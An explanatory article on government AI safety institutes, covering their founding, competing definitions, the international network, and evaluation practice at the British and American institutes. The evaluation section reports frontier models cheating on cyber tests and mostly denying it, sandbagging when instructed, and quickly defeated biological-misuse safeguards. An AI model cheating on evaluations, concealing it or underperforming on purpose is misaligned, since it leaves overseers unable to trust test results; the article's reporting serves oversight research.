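# AI safety institutes: what they are, what they do, and what counts as one

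## How governments came to set up AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises its government about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these bodies. Some of these bodies test models before release, some mostly write guidance, and one is also a regulator. The British and American institutes have both dropped the word "safety" from their names.

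The idea of AI safety institutes emerged in 2023, as governments worked out how to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, until autumn 2023 companies normally briefed officials on what their most powerful models might do. Officials had little means of checking what the companies told them.

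### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The few companies that built the most capable models also ran most of the tests on them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British body, said that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak complained that developers were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest.

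Sunak, then the British prime minister, also said, with slight exaggeration, that only the organisations developing AI were testing it for safety. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that became the institute, reported that a non-profit, ARC Evals, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release. ARC Evals looked at whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Outside testing was small in scale, and no public body did it.

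A good private auditor could have solved the problem of companies testing their own models, so the British case for a state tester rested more heavily on the need for secret knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone making a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which details matter, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The UK government concluded that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security. This is probably the strongest of the arguments from 2023, though it covers only part of what the institutes went on to do.

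The UK government also had little expertise in frontier AI. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce, its department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce counted more than 50 years of collective frontier AI experience among its staff, although almost any measure would have shown a large increase from such a low starting point.

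Sunak tied this to regulation, saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. It would build that understanding first. This can be read as preparation for later rules or as a reason to delay them, and the founding paper supports both readings. In it, the UK government promised that the institute's work would inform the country's regulatory framework, but also stated that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine regulation.

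### Three terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that November but stopped being one as stronger models overtook it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses much the same definition but adds specialised systems with comparably harmful capabilities, which could include a powerful tool for designing biological molecules. British documents from early 2023 use the broader term "foundation model", which covers any model trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many different tasks, whether or not it is among the most capable.

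A *safety evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can or will do in some area of risk. For example, a tester might give a model a series of practice computer networks, tell it to break in, and record how many it gets through and how much human help it needs. The British founding paper set out four areas for early tests:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, in cyberattack, biology, chemistry or disinformation
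- harm to society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to get round them
- loss of control, which includes deceiving human operators and resisting attempts to intervene

A model may be able to deceive its operators but hardly ever do so, so a test of what it can do doesn't establish what it will do. Failure on a test is also hard to interpret. If the model breaks into the practice network, the tester learns that it can, but if it fails, the tester may have set it up badly. The UK government acknowledged this from the start, warning that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities. It said that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for any decision to release one.

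*Pre-deployment access* means that a developer lets an outside body test a model before releasing it. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working on an agreement to give the US institute early access to its next foundation model, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The timing matters because the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. After release it has fewer options, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot take them back because anyone can copy them.

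### From a taskforce to Bletchley

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in March 2023 and gave £100 million on 24 April. The press release for the funding, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is largely about growth. The government modelled the taskforce on the country's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The money was to go into infrastructure for foundation models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption across the economy. They also wanted AI to be safe, mainly so that the public and businesses would trust it enough to use it.

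By September the emphasis had shifted to safety. On the 7th the team renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce and described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. It recruited from DeepMind and AI safety non-profits, and appointed the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio to its advisory board. It also reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving its researchers deep access to their models. When Sunak boasted in October that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other country, he was referring to the same £100 million that ministers had announced in April for adoption and infrastructure as well as safety.

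In that speech, on 26 October, Sunak also announced that the UK would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". A week later the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The two-day summit produced two agreements, each backed by a different group.

On 1 November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern, warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed that their shared agenda would include building up public-sector capability. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration did not require any of them to create an institute.

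The second agreement, made by a much smaller group, came closer to doing so. On 2 November ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not among the countries. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, participants accepted that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations took place, and planned to invest in the capacity to carry them out.

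Accounts differ on how much the companies agreed to. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that they committed to independent testing of their latest models. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the outcome a landmark agreement to test models before release. The chair's text is more cautious than either. Its participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, but it sets no procedure, deadline or consequence for a company that does not share a model. The summit did change expectations, because governments and companies had now agreed in public that judging a model's safety should not be left to its developer alone.

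The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and the United Kingdom launched its own the next day. This order slightly weakens Britain's claim to have the world's first institute, but Britain had the better case in substance because it was renaming an existing team. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the new body as the Taskforce on a permanent footing, with the same chair and advisory board. The British institute's first job was to have a testing process ready for the models that companies expected to release in 2024.

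The United States set up its institute inside an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the federal measurement and standards laboratory. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) announced the institute and assigned it work arising from an executive order that President Biden had signed days earlier. Like its British counterpart, the institute was to evaluate advanced models, but the announcement gave at least as much space to developing standards, including standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to providing test environments for outside researchers.

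### From two institutes to a network

Japan launched the next institute on 14 February 2024. It had chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the position to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common principles for advanced AI. The economy ministry's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), lists three provisional tasks for the institute: research on criteria and standards for safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and work with similar institutes abroad. It names the British and American institutes as partners. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the three institutes as the "first wave" and finds that the process that led to Bletchley influenced all of them.

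Other governments set up similar bodies in different ways. The EU launched its AI Office in early 2024 to help implement its new AI law. Singapore had agreed at the time of the Bletchley summit to work with the British on tools for testing frontier models, and in May 2024 it designated an existing university research centre as its institute.

These separate efforts became a group at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of institutes based on it. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's list, the signatories were the same eleven governments that took part in the testing session at Bletchley. The Network grew out of that smaller meeting of like-minded governments, and most of the countries that signed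 the Bletchley Declaration, including China, have never been part of it.

The signatories of the Seoul Statement wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" and to make the work of different institutes compatible. They listed things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations together. But as CSIS pointed out, they set no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them. They also did not settle who would lead or how the group would make decisions.

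The group's membership changed before it first met. In September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the list for the first meeting. It included Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, but not Germany or Italy, which had. The list had ten members, and Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still listed the same ten in July 2026, with the UK as coordinator.

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Shortly beforehand, CSIS found that the members were at very different stages. The US institute had been operating only since early that year. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU were still hiring and setting priorities. Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would create an institute, so a government could evidently join the Network without having one or promising to create one.

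The Network took a new name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2026 it met in Seoul again and completed its first joint guidance for evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The two founding institutes have new names as well. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one's new name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

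The table lists each member's body under its current name. Where a government gave the role to an existing organisation, as Singapore did, the date is when it did so.

| Member | Body | Founded |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| European Union | EU AI Office | Early 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 |
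| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Kenya | No institute announced when it joined in 2024 | – |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 |

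## What makes a body an AI safety institute: the proposed definitions

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a university research centre, the EU gave it to an office that also enforces a law, and Kenya joined the Network without an institute. It is not obvious what these have in common with the British body. Later writers keep returning to the definition that Araujo and colleagues drew up in October 2024, when the oldest institutes were less than a year old.

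They wanted a definition for three reasons. Without one, governments thinking of founding an institute might find the different models confusing. The Network might struggle to decide who could join, and countries outside it might feel unfairly excluded. And people debating the institutes' strengths and weaknesses need to know what distinguishes them from other public bodies. One definition may not serve all of these purposes, because a government founding an institute wants guidance on how to build one, while the Network needs a membership rule it can defend to a country it turns away.

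### The definition drawn from the first wave

Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as "safety-focused, governmental, technical institutions" whose purpose is to evaluate advanced AI systems and help make them safe.

They use "safety-focused" to refer to safety in the sense of the Bletchley Declaration, which is mainly about the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that existing agencies can deal with AI in their own sectors, but that frontier models change so quickly that a government needs a dedicated body to keep up.

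"Governmental" means that the institute belongs to the state, which gives it money, authority and sometimes sensitive information from other agencies. This probably also helps it get access to models, since a company that refuses a voluntary test risks tougher rules from the same government.

"Technical" means that specialists form the core of the staff and work on the substance of AI safety. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for proposing to make AI safer by having systems debate each other. But governments with an institute often have other expert units. Araujo and colleagues cite Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme is governmental, technical and concerned with AI safety, so these three traits aren't enough on their own to make a body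 an AI safety institute.

The definition also has a negative half. Araujo and colleagues list three things that they consider "relatively incompatible" with the first wave, and give a reason for each:

- Responsibility for all AI matters. AI policy is already a large field and will keep growing. They would leave it to a group of agencies or a senior ministry, so that the institute can concentrate on one urgent problem, which is finding out how to make advanced models safe.
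- Complex bureaucracy. The institutes have gained from being small, expert and quick. Bodies that allocate budgets, distribute welfare or make political appointments need elaborate procedures to keep those decisions fair and open. An institute that does none of this can manage with less.
- Regulatory powers. These would bring the procedures back, and would draw the institute into the politics of an economically important industry.

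Finally, Araujo and colleagues identify research, standards and cooperation as an institute's three functions. All three include work other than evaluations, but evaluations connect them. An institute does research when it works out how to measure a dangerous capability in a way that others can repeat. Once a test is good enough, it can become the basis of a shared protocol or benchmark, which they count as standards work. Governments and companies that use the same tests then have something specific to cooperate on.

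This was partly a forecast at the time. All three institutes behind the definition had announced work on evaluations, but only the British one had published much. Japan's already fitted the definition only loosely, since it had said it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on tests that other institutes had built.

### Does the ban on regulators define anything?

The summary of the October 2024 report lists "No regulatory powers" among the fundamental characteristics of the first wave, but the body says only that the institutes have "typically" not received hard regulatory powers "so far". Araujo and colleagues call their account "a simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription". The first wave is also a small sample of three young institutes, and not a very independent one, because the British preparations for Bletchley had influenced all of them.

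The reasons for the exclusion also don't justify making it part of a definition. Araujo and colleagues argue that regulatory duties would make an institute slower and more political. They may well be right, but a slow and political institute would still be an institute. Likewise, if the UK institute became more bureaucratic, nobody would say that it had become a different kind of body.

Araujo and colleagues also don't apply the exclusion to the wider category. They count the EU AI Office among seven "AISI-like institutions" although it regulates. A month later Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, defined the institutes as "government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI", with no mention of regulation. Oliver Guest co-wrote both texts. The later one says the EU office's regulatory role and lack of research make it "unlike any other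 AISI", which implies that the office is an AISI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, gives a similar definition. It takes the three traits from Araujo and colleagues and describes the institutes in general as "state-backed technical bodies" that test advanced AI.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) provides better evidence for the exclusion than the first three cases do. It found an AI safety institute or equivalent evaluation body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, and none of the named institutes held enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 AI-specific governance bodies in the survey had such powers, and one of the four existed only in a bill. The pattern has outlasted the first wave. But the survey's interpretation is that governments set up these institutes to measure and advise, and that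 attaching consequences to their findings would be "a question of mandate". Governments could therefore add enforcement powers by changing the institutes' mandates.

The diplomatic texts don't settle the matter either. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", and promised to nurture networks between them. The declaration lists supervisory bodies separately from institutes, so the drafters may have considered them different things. But they expected the two to work together, and the wording doesn't rule out one body being both.

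The exclusion therefore works as a description of the first wave, a historical group with fixed members. Including it in a general definition would turn a common feature into a requirement, and the basis for that requirement would be advice about good management.

### Simpler tests

Other writers and governments have used shorter tests, often without presenting them as tests. A good test would be one that every AI safety institute passes and nothing else does.

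The easiest criterion to apply is the name. The October 2024 report's list of seven included Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and France's AI Evaluation Center, although Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, took the report to cover only jurisdictions that explicitly use the term "AI Safety Institute". If the name were necessary, the two founding institutes would have left the category when they dropped the word "safety". The name isn't sufficient either, because anyone can adopt it. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a new local body, shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" in 2024, which Elmgren and Guest saw as part of a contest for promotion to the national level.

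A test by function is better, since it concerns the work governments wanted done. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a report by Kore and Dhawan for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, defines an institute as a "state-backed specialised entity" with three objectives: to evaluate AI systems, to conduct safety research, and to help governments, industry and academia exchange information. Kore and Dhawan adapt this definition from Araujo and colleagues but soften the part about regulation, writing that institutes generally lack direct regulatory power, "although this varies by jurisdiction".

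It is hard to decide how many of the three functions a body must perform. Requiring all three puts Japan's institute in doubt, because it said it would do no research and development, while requiring only one makes the category very wide. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) takes the wide view, commending government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", that facilitate "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The word "including" implies that even this statement does not treat every such institution as an AI safety institute.

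China shows what happens when someone applies the functional test to a country that has not named an institute. For IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, researchers at a US think tank looked for government-linked Chinese bodies doing work like that of the British and American institutes. They recommended five. One was a ministry think tank that runs evaluations, another was a committee of the national standards body, and the other three were research institutes, one of them at a university. Between them the five covered the functions, but a foreign official who wanted to telephone China's AI safety institute would still not have known whom to call. (China has since presented a consortium of existing institutions as its counterpart, though DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that it was a formal government office.)

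If designation is the test, an AI safety institute is whatever body a government puts forward as one. This tells other governments which body to contact. When the US government called the Network's first meeting, it wanted experts from each member's AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). In practice, each government decided which office was equivalent.

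Designation alone is too generous a test. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank CFG, argues under the heading "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute" that the European Commission designed the office for something else and gave it this role afterwards. Whether or not this complaint is fair to the office, it makes sense only if a government can designate the wrong body. Some form of designation does seem necessary, because no organisation can appoint itself to speak for a country. But the word "equivalent" still requires a functional test, since someone has to say what the office must be equivalent to.

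Membership of the Network does little to settle what counts as an institute. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" and as "technical organisations", and did not bar regulators. Kenya and Australia showed that a country could be a member without having an institute. Membership was not necessary either, because the British institute had been operating for a year before the Network first met.

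But membership can come before the work and perhaps encourage it. Kenya had no institute when the Network invited it, but in 2025 its AI Safety Institute took part in a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers designed tasks about scams such as phishing and impersonation, prepared test data in Kiswahili, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity part of the exercise. This work meets any functional test for an institute.

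The last of these tests is descent from the British model. The UK government favours this account. Its press release *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes* presents the Network as having come "after the UK launched the world's first last year". The account is partly true. Elmgren and Guest point out that the official Japanese name of Japan's institute is the English words written in Japanese script, and that its logo looks much like the British one. But Singapore's centre dates from 2022, and the EU began designing its system of AI governance in 2021, so neither can have started as a copy of a British body founded in 2023. Descent explains why many of the institutes resemble one another, but both the original institute and its copies can change a great deal after they are founded.

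### Four invented cases

Comparing hypothetical institutes that differ in only one respect makes it easier to see which differences matter, because real institutes differ in many ways at once.

CSIS defines AI safety institutes as "publicly funded research institutions" focused on risks from the frontier. A university laboratory funded by a government grant would fully meet that definition if it tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities and published papers about them, even if no minister had asked it to do anything in particular. Singapore's institute, which is part of Nanyang Technological University, looks much like such a laboratory, but the government has also given it a public task. The government can ask it to test a particular model, and other governments know that it speaks for Singapore. A grant alone doesn't give a laboratory that role. If the government asked the laboratory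 to take it on, the laboratory could become an institute without hiring anyone or changing its experiments.

A private company that evaluates models under a government contract passes the functional test if "state-backed" includes being paid by the state. It may have better testers than any ministry, and the government could clear some of them to see classified material. But the company can have other clients, possibly including the developers whose models it tests, and it can decline to renew the contract. It also lacks most of what Araujo and colleagues value in a governmental body: legitimacy, an agenda set by public interest, and the influence that comes from belonging to the government that could legislate. The company is better described as a supplier to an institute. A government might still appoint it to represent the country abroad, and it would then pass the designation test, which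 is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

The supplier's customer is also hard to classify. A ministry unit might work only on the safety of advanced AI, write guidance and attend the Network's meetings, but buy in every test. It is plainly governmental, but whether it is technical depends on what its staff can do with the results. CSIS says that the institutes give governments "in-house technical expertise", and this unit seems to have none. Buying tests does not in itself disqualify it, since Japan's institute planned to use tests from abroad, and even a strong laboratory might sensibly pay someone else to build a tool. But the unit is only a procurement office if nobody in it could tell a good test from a bad one, or notice that a contractor had set a model up so poorly that it failed a task it could have done. The ministry would then be roughly where British officials were before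 2023, except that it would depend on a contractor's word instead of a developer's. With five or six good scientists to specify the tests and challenge the results, the unit would be a small institute.

Finally, suppose an institute already tests frontier models with the developers' consent, and a new law lets it compel them to submit to testing. Its staff, tests, name, history and seat in the Network all stay the same. It is still an AI safety institute by every simple test, and only the exclusion of regulatory powers would disqualify it.

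Legal authority to demand information is already regulatory power, so it doesn't help to reply that the institute still couldn't fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. A better reply is that the law would gradually change the institute. Developers might send lawyers to meetings where they used to send engineers, and the institute would need procedures for appeals. These are the drawbacks that Araujo and colleagues had in mind, and they could be serious. But they would emerge over months or years and affect how well the institute works, so it would be strange if it stopped being an AI safety institute as soon as the law took effect.

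### A cluster definition

The cases suggest that some traits matter more than others but few are indispensable. One response is a cluster definition, which requires no particular trait. It lists typical features and counts a body as an AI safety institute if it has enough of them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about the word "game". Card games, ball games and solitaire overlap in many ways, but no single feature is common to all of them.

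Araujo and colleagues come close to this in practice. They describe the first wave as "one cluster of similar AISIs", and they justify including bodies with other names by noting that analysts already group them together because of their similar purposes and histories, that some governments call their own bodies AI safety institutes, and that the bodies play that role at international meetings. This justification combines function, descent, designation and something like membership.

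The table shows how a cluster definition would handle the invented cases, using seven features drawn from the various tests.

| Feature | University laboratory | Private evaluator | Ministry unit that buys its tests | Institute with new power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to government | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Focuses on the safety of advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has its own technical staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
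| Runs its own tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writes guidance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Represents its country abroad | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has no regulatory power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The institute with the new power scores highest, which seems right, since it has lost only one typical feature. But the other results depend heavily on the threshold and the weights, which the definition doesn't specify. With a threshold of five, the ministry unit qualifies and the laboratory doesn't, even though the laboratory is the one that can test a model. With a threshold of four, every candidate qualifies. If technical staff count double, the laboratory, the evaluator and the ministry unit tie at five.

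Researchers comparing institutes can tolerate this, because they can include a doubtful body, say why it is doubtful, and check whether their conclusions change without it. A cluster definition also does not need revising each time an institute gains a power or drops a word from its name.

A network that decides on admissions has a harder time, because any applicant refused for lacking a feature could point to a member that once lacked it too. If the Network turned down an applicant for having no institute, the applicant could cite Kenya and Australia in 2024. If the objection were that its office was a regulator, it could cite the EU, and if the objection were that its institute sat in a university, it could cite Singapore. The Network could answer that its members have enough of the other features, but it would then have to publish the weight of each feature and the threshold for admission,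 which would amount to an ordinary rule with a points system.

A strict definition would also have a drawback, since it might exclude some of the Network's existing members. In 2024 the Network avoided deciding how strict to be. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and thought it was better understood as a gathering of different entities than as a single entity.

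That vagueness also affects governments that have not yet decided whether to found an institute. Elmgren and Guest describe this problem for China in 2024: it would be embarrassing to build an institute on a Western model and then have the Network refuse it, so the risk of refusal was a reason not to build one. With a published rule, China or any other government would have known before spending the money whether its institute would qualify. But the rule would also have left members less free to refuse a candidate, especially the United States, whose reluctance about China had little to do with the definition of an institute.

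Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers. Countries with an established institute "or equivalent national bodies" would be core members, who could vote and access all shared resources but would need strong cybersecurity. Countries whose efforts were just beginning would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Associate status could also suit a country that did serious safety work but that core members did not want to work with closely, for security or geopolitical reasons. Companies, universities and others with useful expertise could be observers.

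The tiers make a mistake about a doubtful case less serious, because the Network would no longer have to choose between full membership and nothing. They still require judgment, because the top tier again uses the word "equivalent". Adan and colleagues also warned that formal ranks could disappoint countries that had expected a higher one.

CSIS suggested that applicants should show a minimum of expertise and capacity before they join. This approach depends less on the definition and seems more promising. The Network could ask any applicant, whether a university centre or a regulator, if it can keep a sensitive test set secure or contribute people who know how to build an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* already codes what every member institute did in the Network's three published joint testing exercises. An admission rule based on that kind of evidence could leave the definition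 loose, and refused applicants would know what they had to learn to do.

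## Research and testing: the function most institutes share

It would make sense for the Network to ask applicants to show that they can help build an evaluation, because evaluations make up most of its members' research. Of the seven bodies that Araujo and colleagues compared in 2024, six had evaluations among their main activities. The exception was Singapore's, which has since led much of the Network's joint testing. But the amount of work that institutes put into evaluations varies widely. One institute builds a simulated company network and tests an unreleased model in it, while another translates someone else's questions and marks the answers.

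### From a worry to a result

An evaluation starts with a worry, for example that a criminal with little skill could use a model to break into a company. An institute has to choose which worries to spend staff time on, and the choice matters because testers mostly find the problems they look for. The UK institute, usually called AISI, had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, when it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers the areas the institute set out at its founding, and also the emotional effects of chatbots.

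The worry is too vague to test directly, so staff turn it into tasks with results they can check. The simplest hacking task is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the model must exploit a weakness to reach a short piece of hidden text. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long chain of steps. In biology, testers ask open-ended questions or request laboratory instructions and mark the answers against a scheme, because there is no hidden text to find.

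Institutes keep many of these tasks secret because publishing them would help attackers in some cases and make the tests less useful in others. A developer might train a model on a published test, perhaps by accident, and the model would then score well from memory.

Next the institute needs access to the model, which anyone can download if the developer has published the weights. For a closed model the institute needs the developer's cooperation, especially to turn off the safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try. In Britain that cooperation is voluntary, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the country's rules.

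The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which is easy to get wrong. They usually put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% of the ordinary one's computing budget to reach a 25% success rate. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A low score can therefore result from a weak model, a poor scaffold or too little computing.

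Scoring a captured flag is simple in principle, because a program can check the text. But a model might get the flag without doing the hacking, for instance by finding a file the testers left within reach. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI checked had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to study the record of the agent's actions as well as the final score.

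The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. As of December 2025, it had not caught a model sandbagging in a test without being told to. This is only moderately reassuring, because AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

Finally, the institute reports what it found, in different detail for different readers. When AISI's staff attack a model's safeguards, the developer needs the details of the attack to repair the weakness, while ministers need to know how serious the risk is. The public might get only a summary. AISI disclosed, for example, that its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another system released six months later, but it named neither system.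 According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

### A British evaluation: help in the laboratory

AISI's work on biology is a good example of the whole procedure because it went in stages from testing what a model knows to testing what a person can do with its help.

AISI first tested models' knowledge. It wrote two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the biologists, which works out to about 61% of the marks.

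A model that does well on exam questions may still be useless in a laboratory. AISI therefore asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, for procedures with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Other AI models graded the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant the protocol lacked at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI tested a selection in a real laboratory to check that protocols with good grades worked.

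The testers then asked two groups of non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, this result would mean that about one in three succeeded with a model.

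This is the most useful number in the series because it compares the model with what people would otherwise have used, though it still concerns writing. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The extra consultation may not have caused the success, since diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

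The British government wanted to know how quickly frontier AI as a whole was gaining dangerous abilities, and whether protections were keeping up. AISI explicitly did not aim to compare particular models or developers, and most of its charts track the best result so far. The work also had a public purpose, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". Trends serve that purpose better than league tables, but a company choosing between two models would learn little from the report.

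### An American assessment: how far behind is GLM-5.2?

The US center has published assessments that name and rank individual models. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) a month later. The assessment covers the model's abilities, resistance to attack and safeguards, and compares it with leading American and Chinese models.

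CAISI didn't need permission to download the model's weights, and it ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. To check that it hadn't accidentally impaired the model's performance, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. It also used Z.ai's suggested prompt for mathematics, without which scores were 5–10% lower. For the closed American models, it ran the ability tests on versions with system-level safeguards disabled.

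The table gives some of the scores, rounded to whole percentages. GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model and Mythos Preview an Anthropic one.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 42 | 78 | 80 |
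| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91 | 96 | 93 |

The gap between the three models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond they are almost level, partly because their scores are already near the maximum. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scores roughly half as high as the other two. Secrecy explains only some of this difference, because the gap is just as wide on ExploitBench, which is public.

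To combine such results, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method from human exams. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, here from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On its chart scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task ten times in eleven. The method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. But it reduces ability to one number, so a model that is very good at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score. CAISI partly dealt with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

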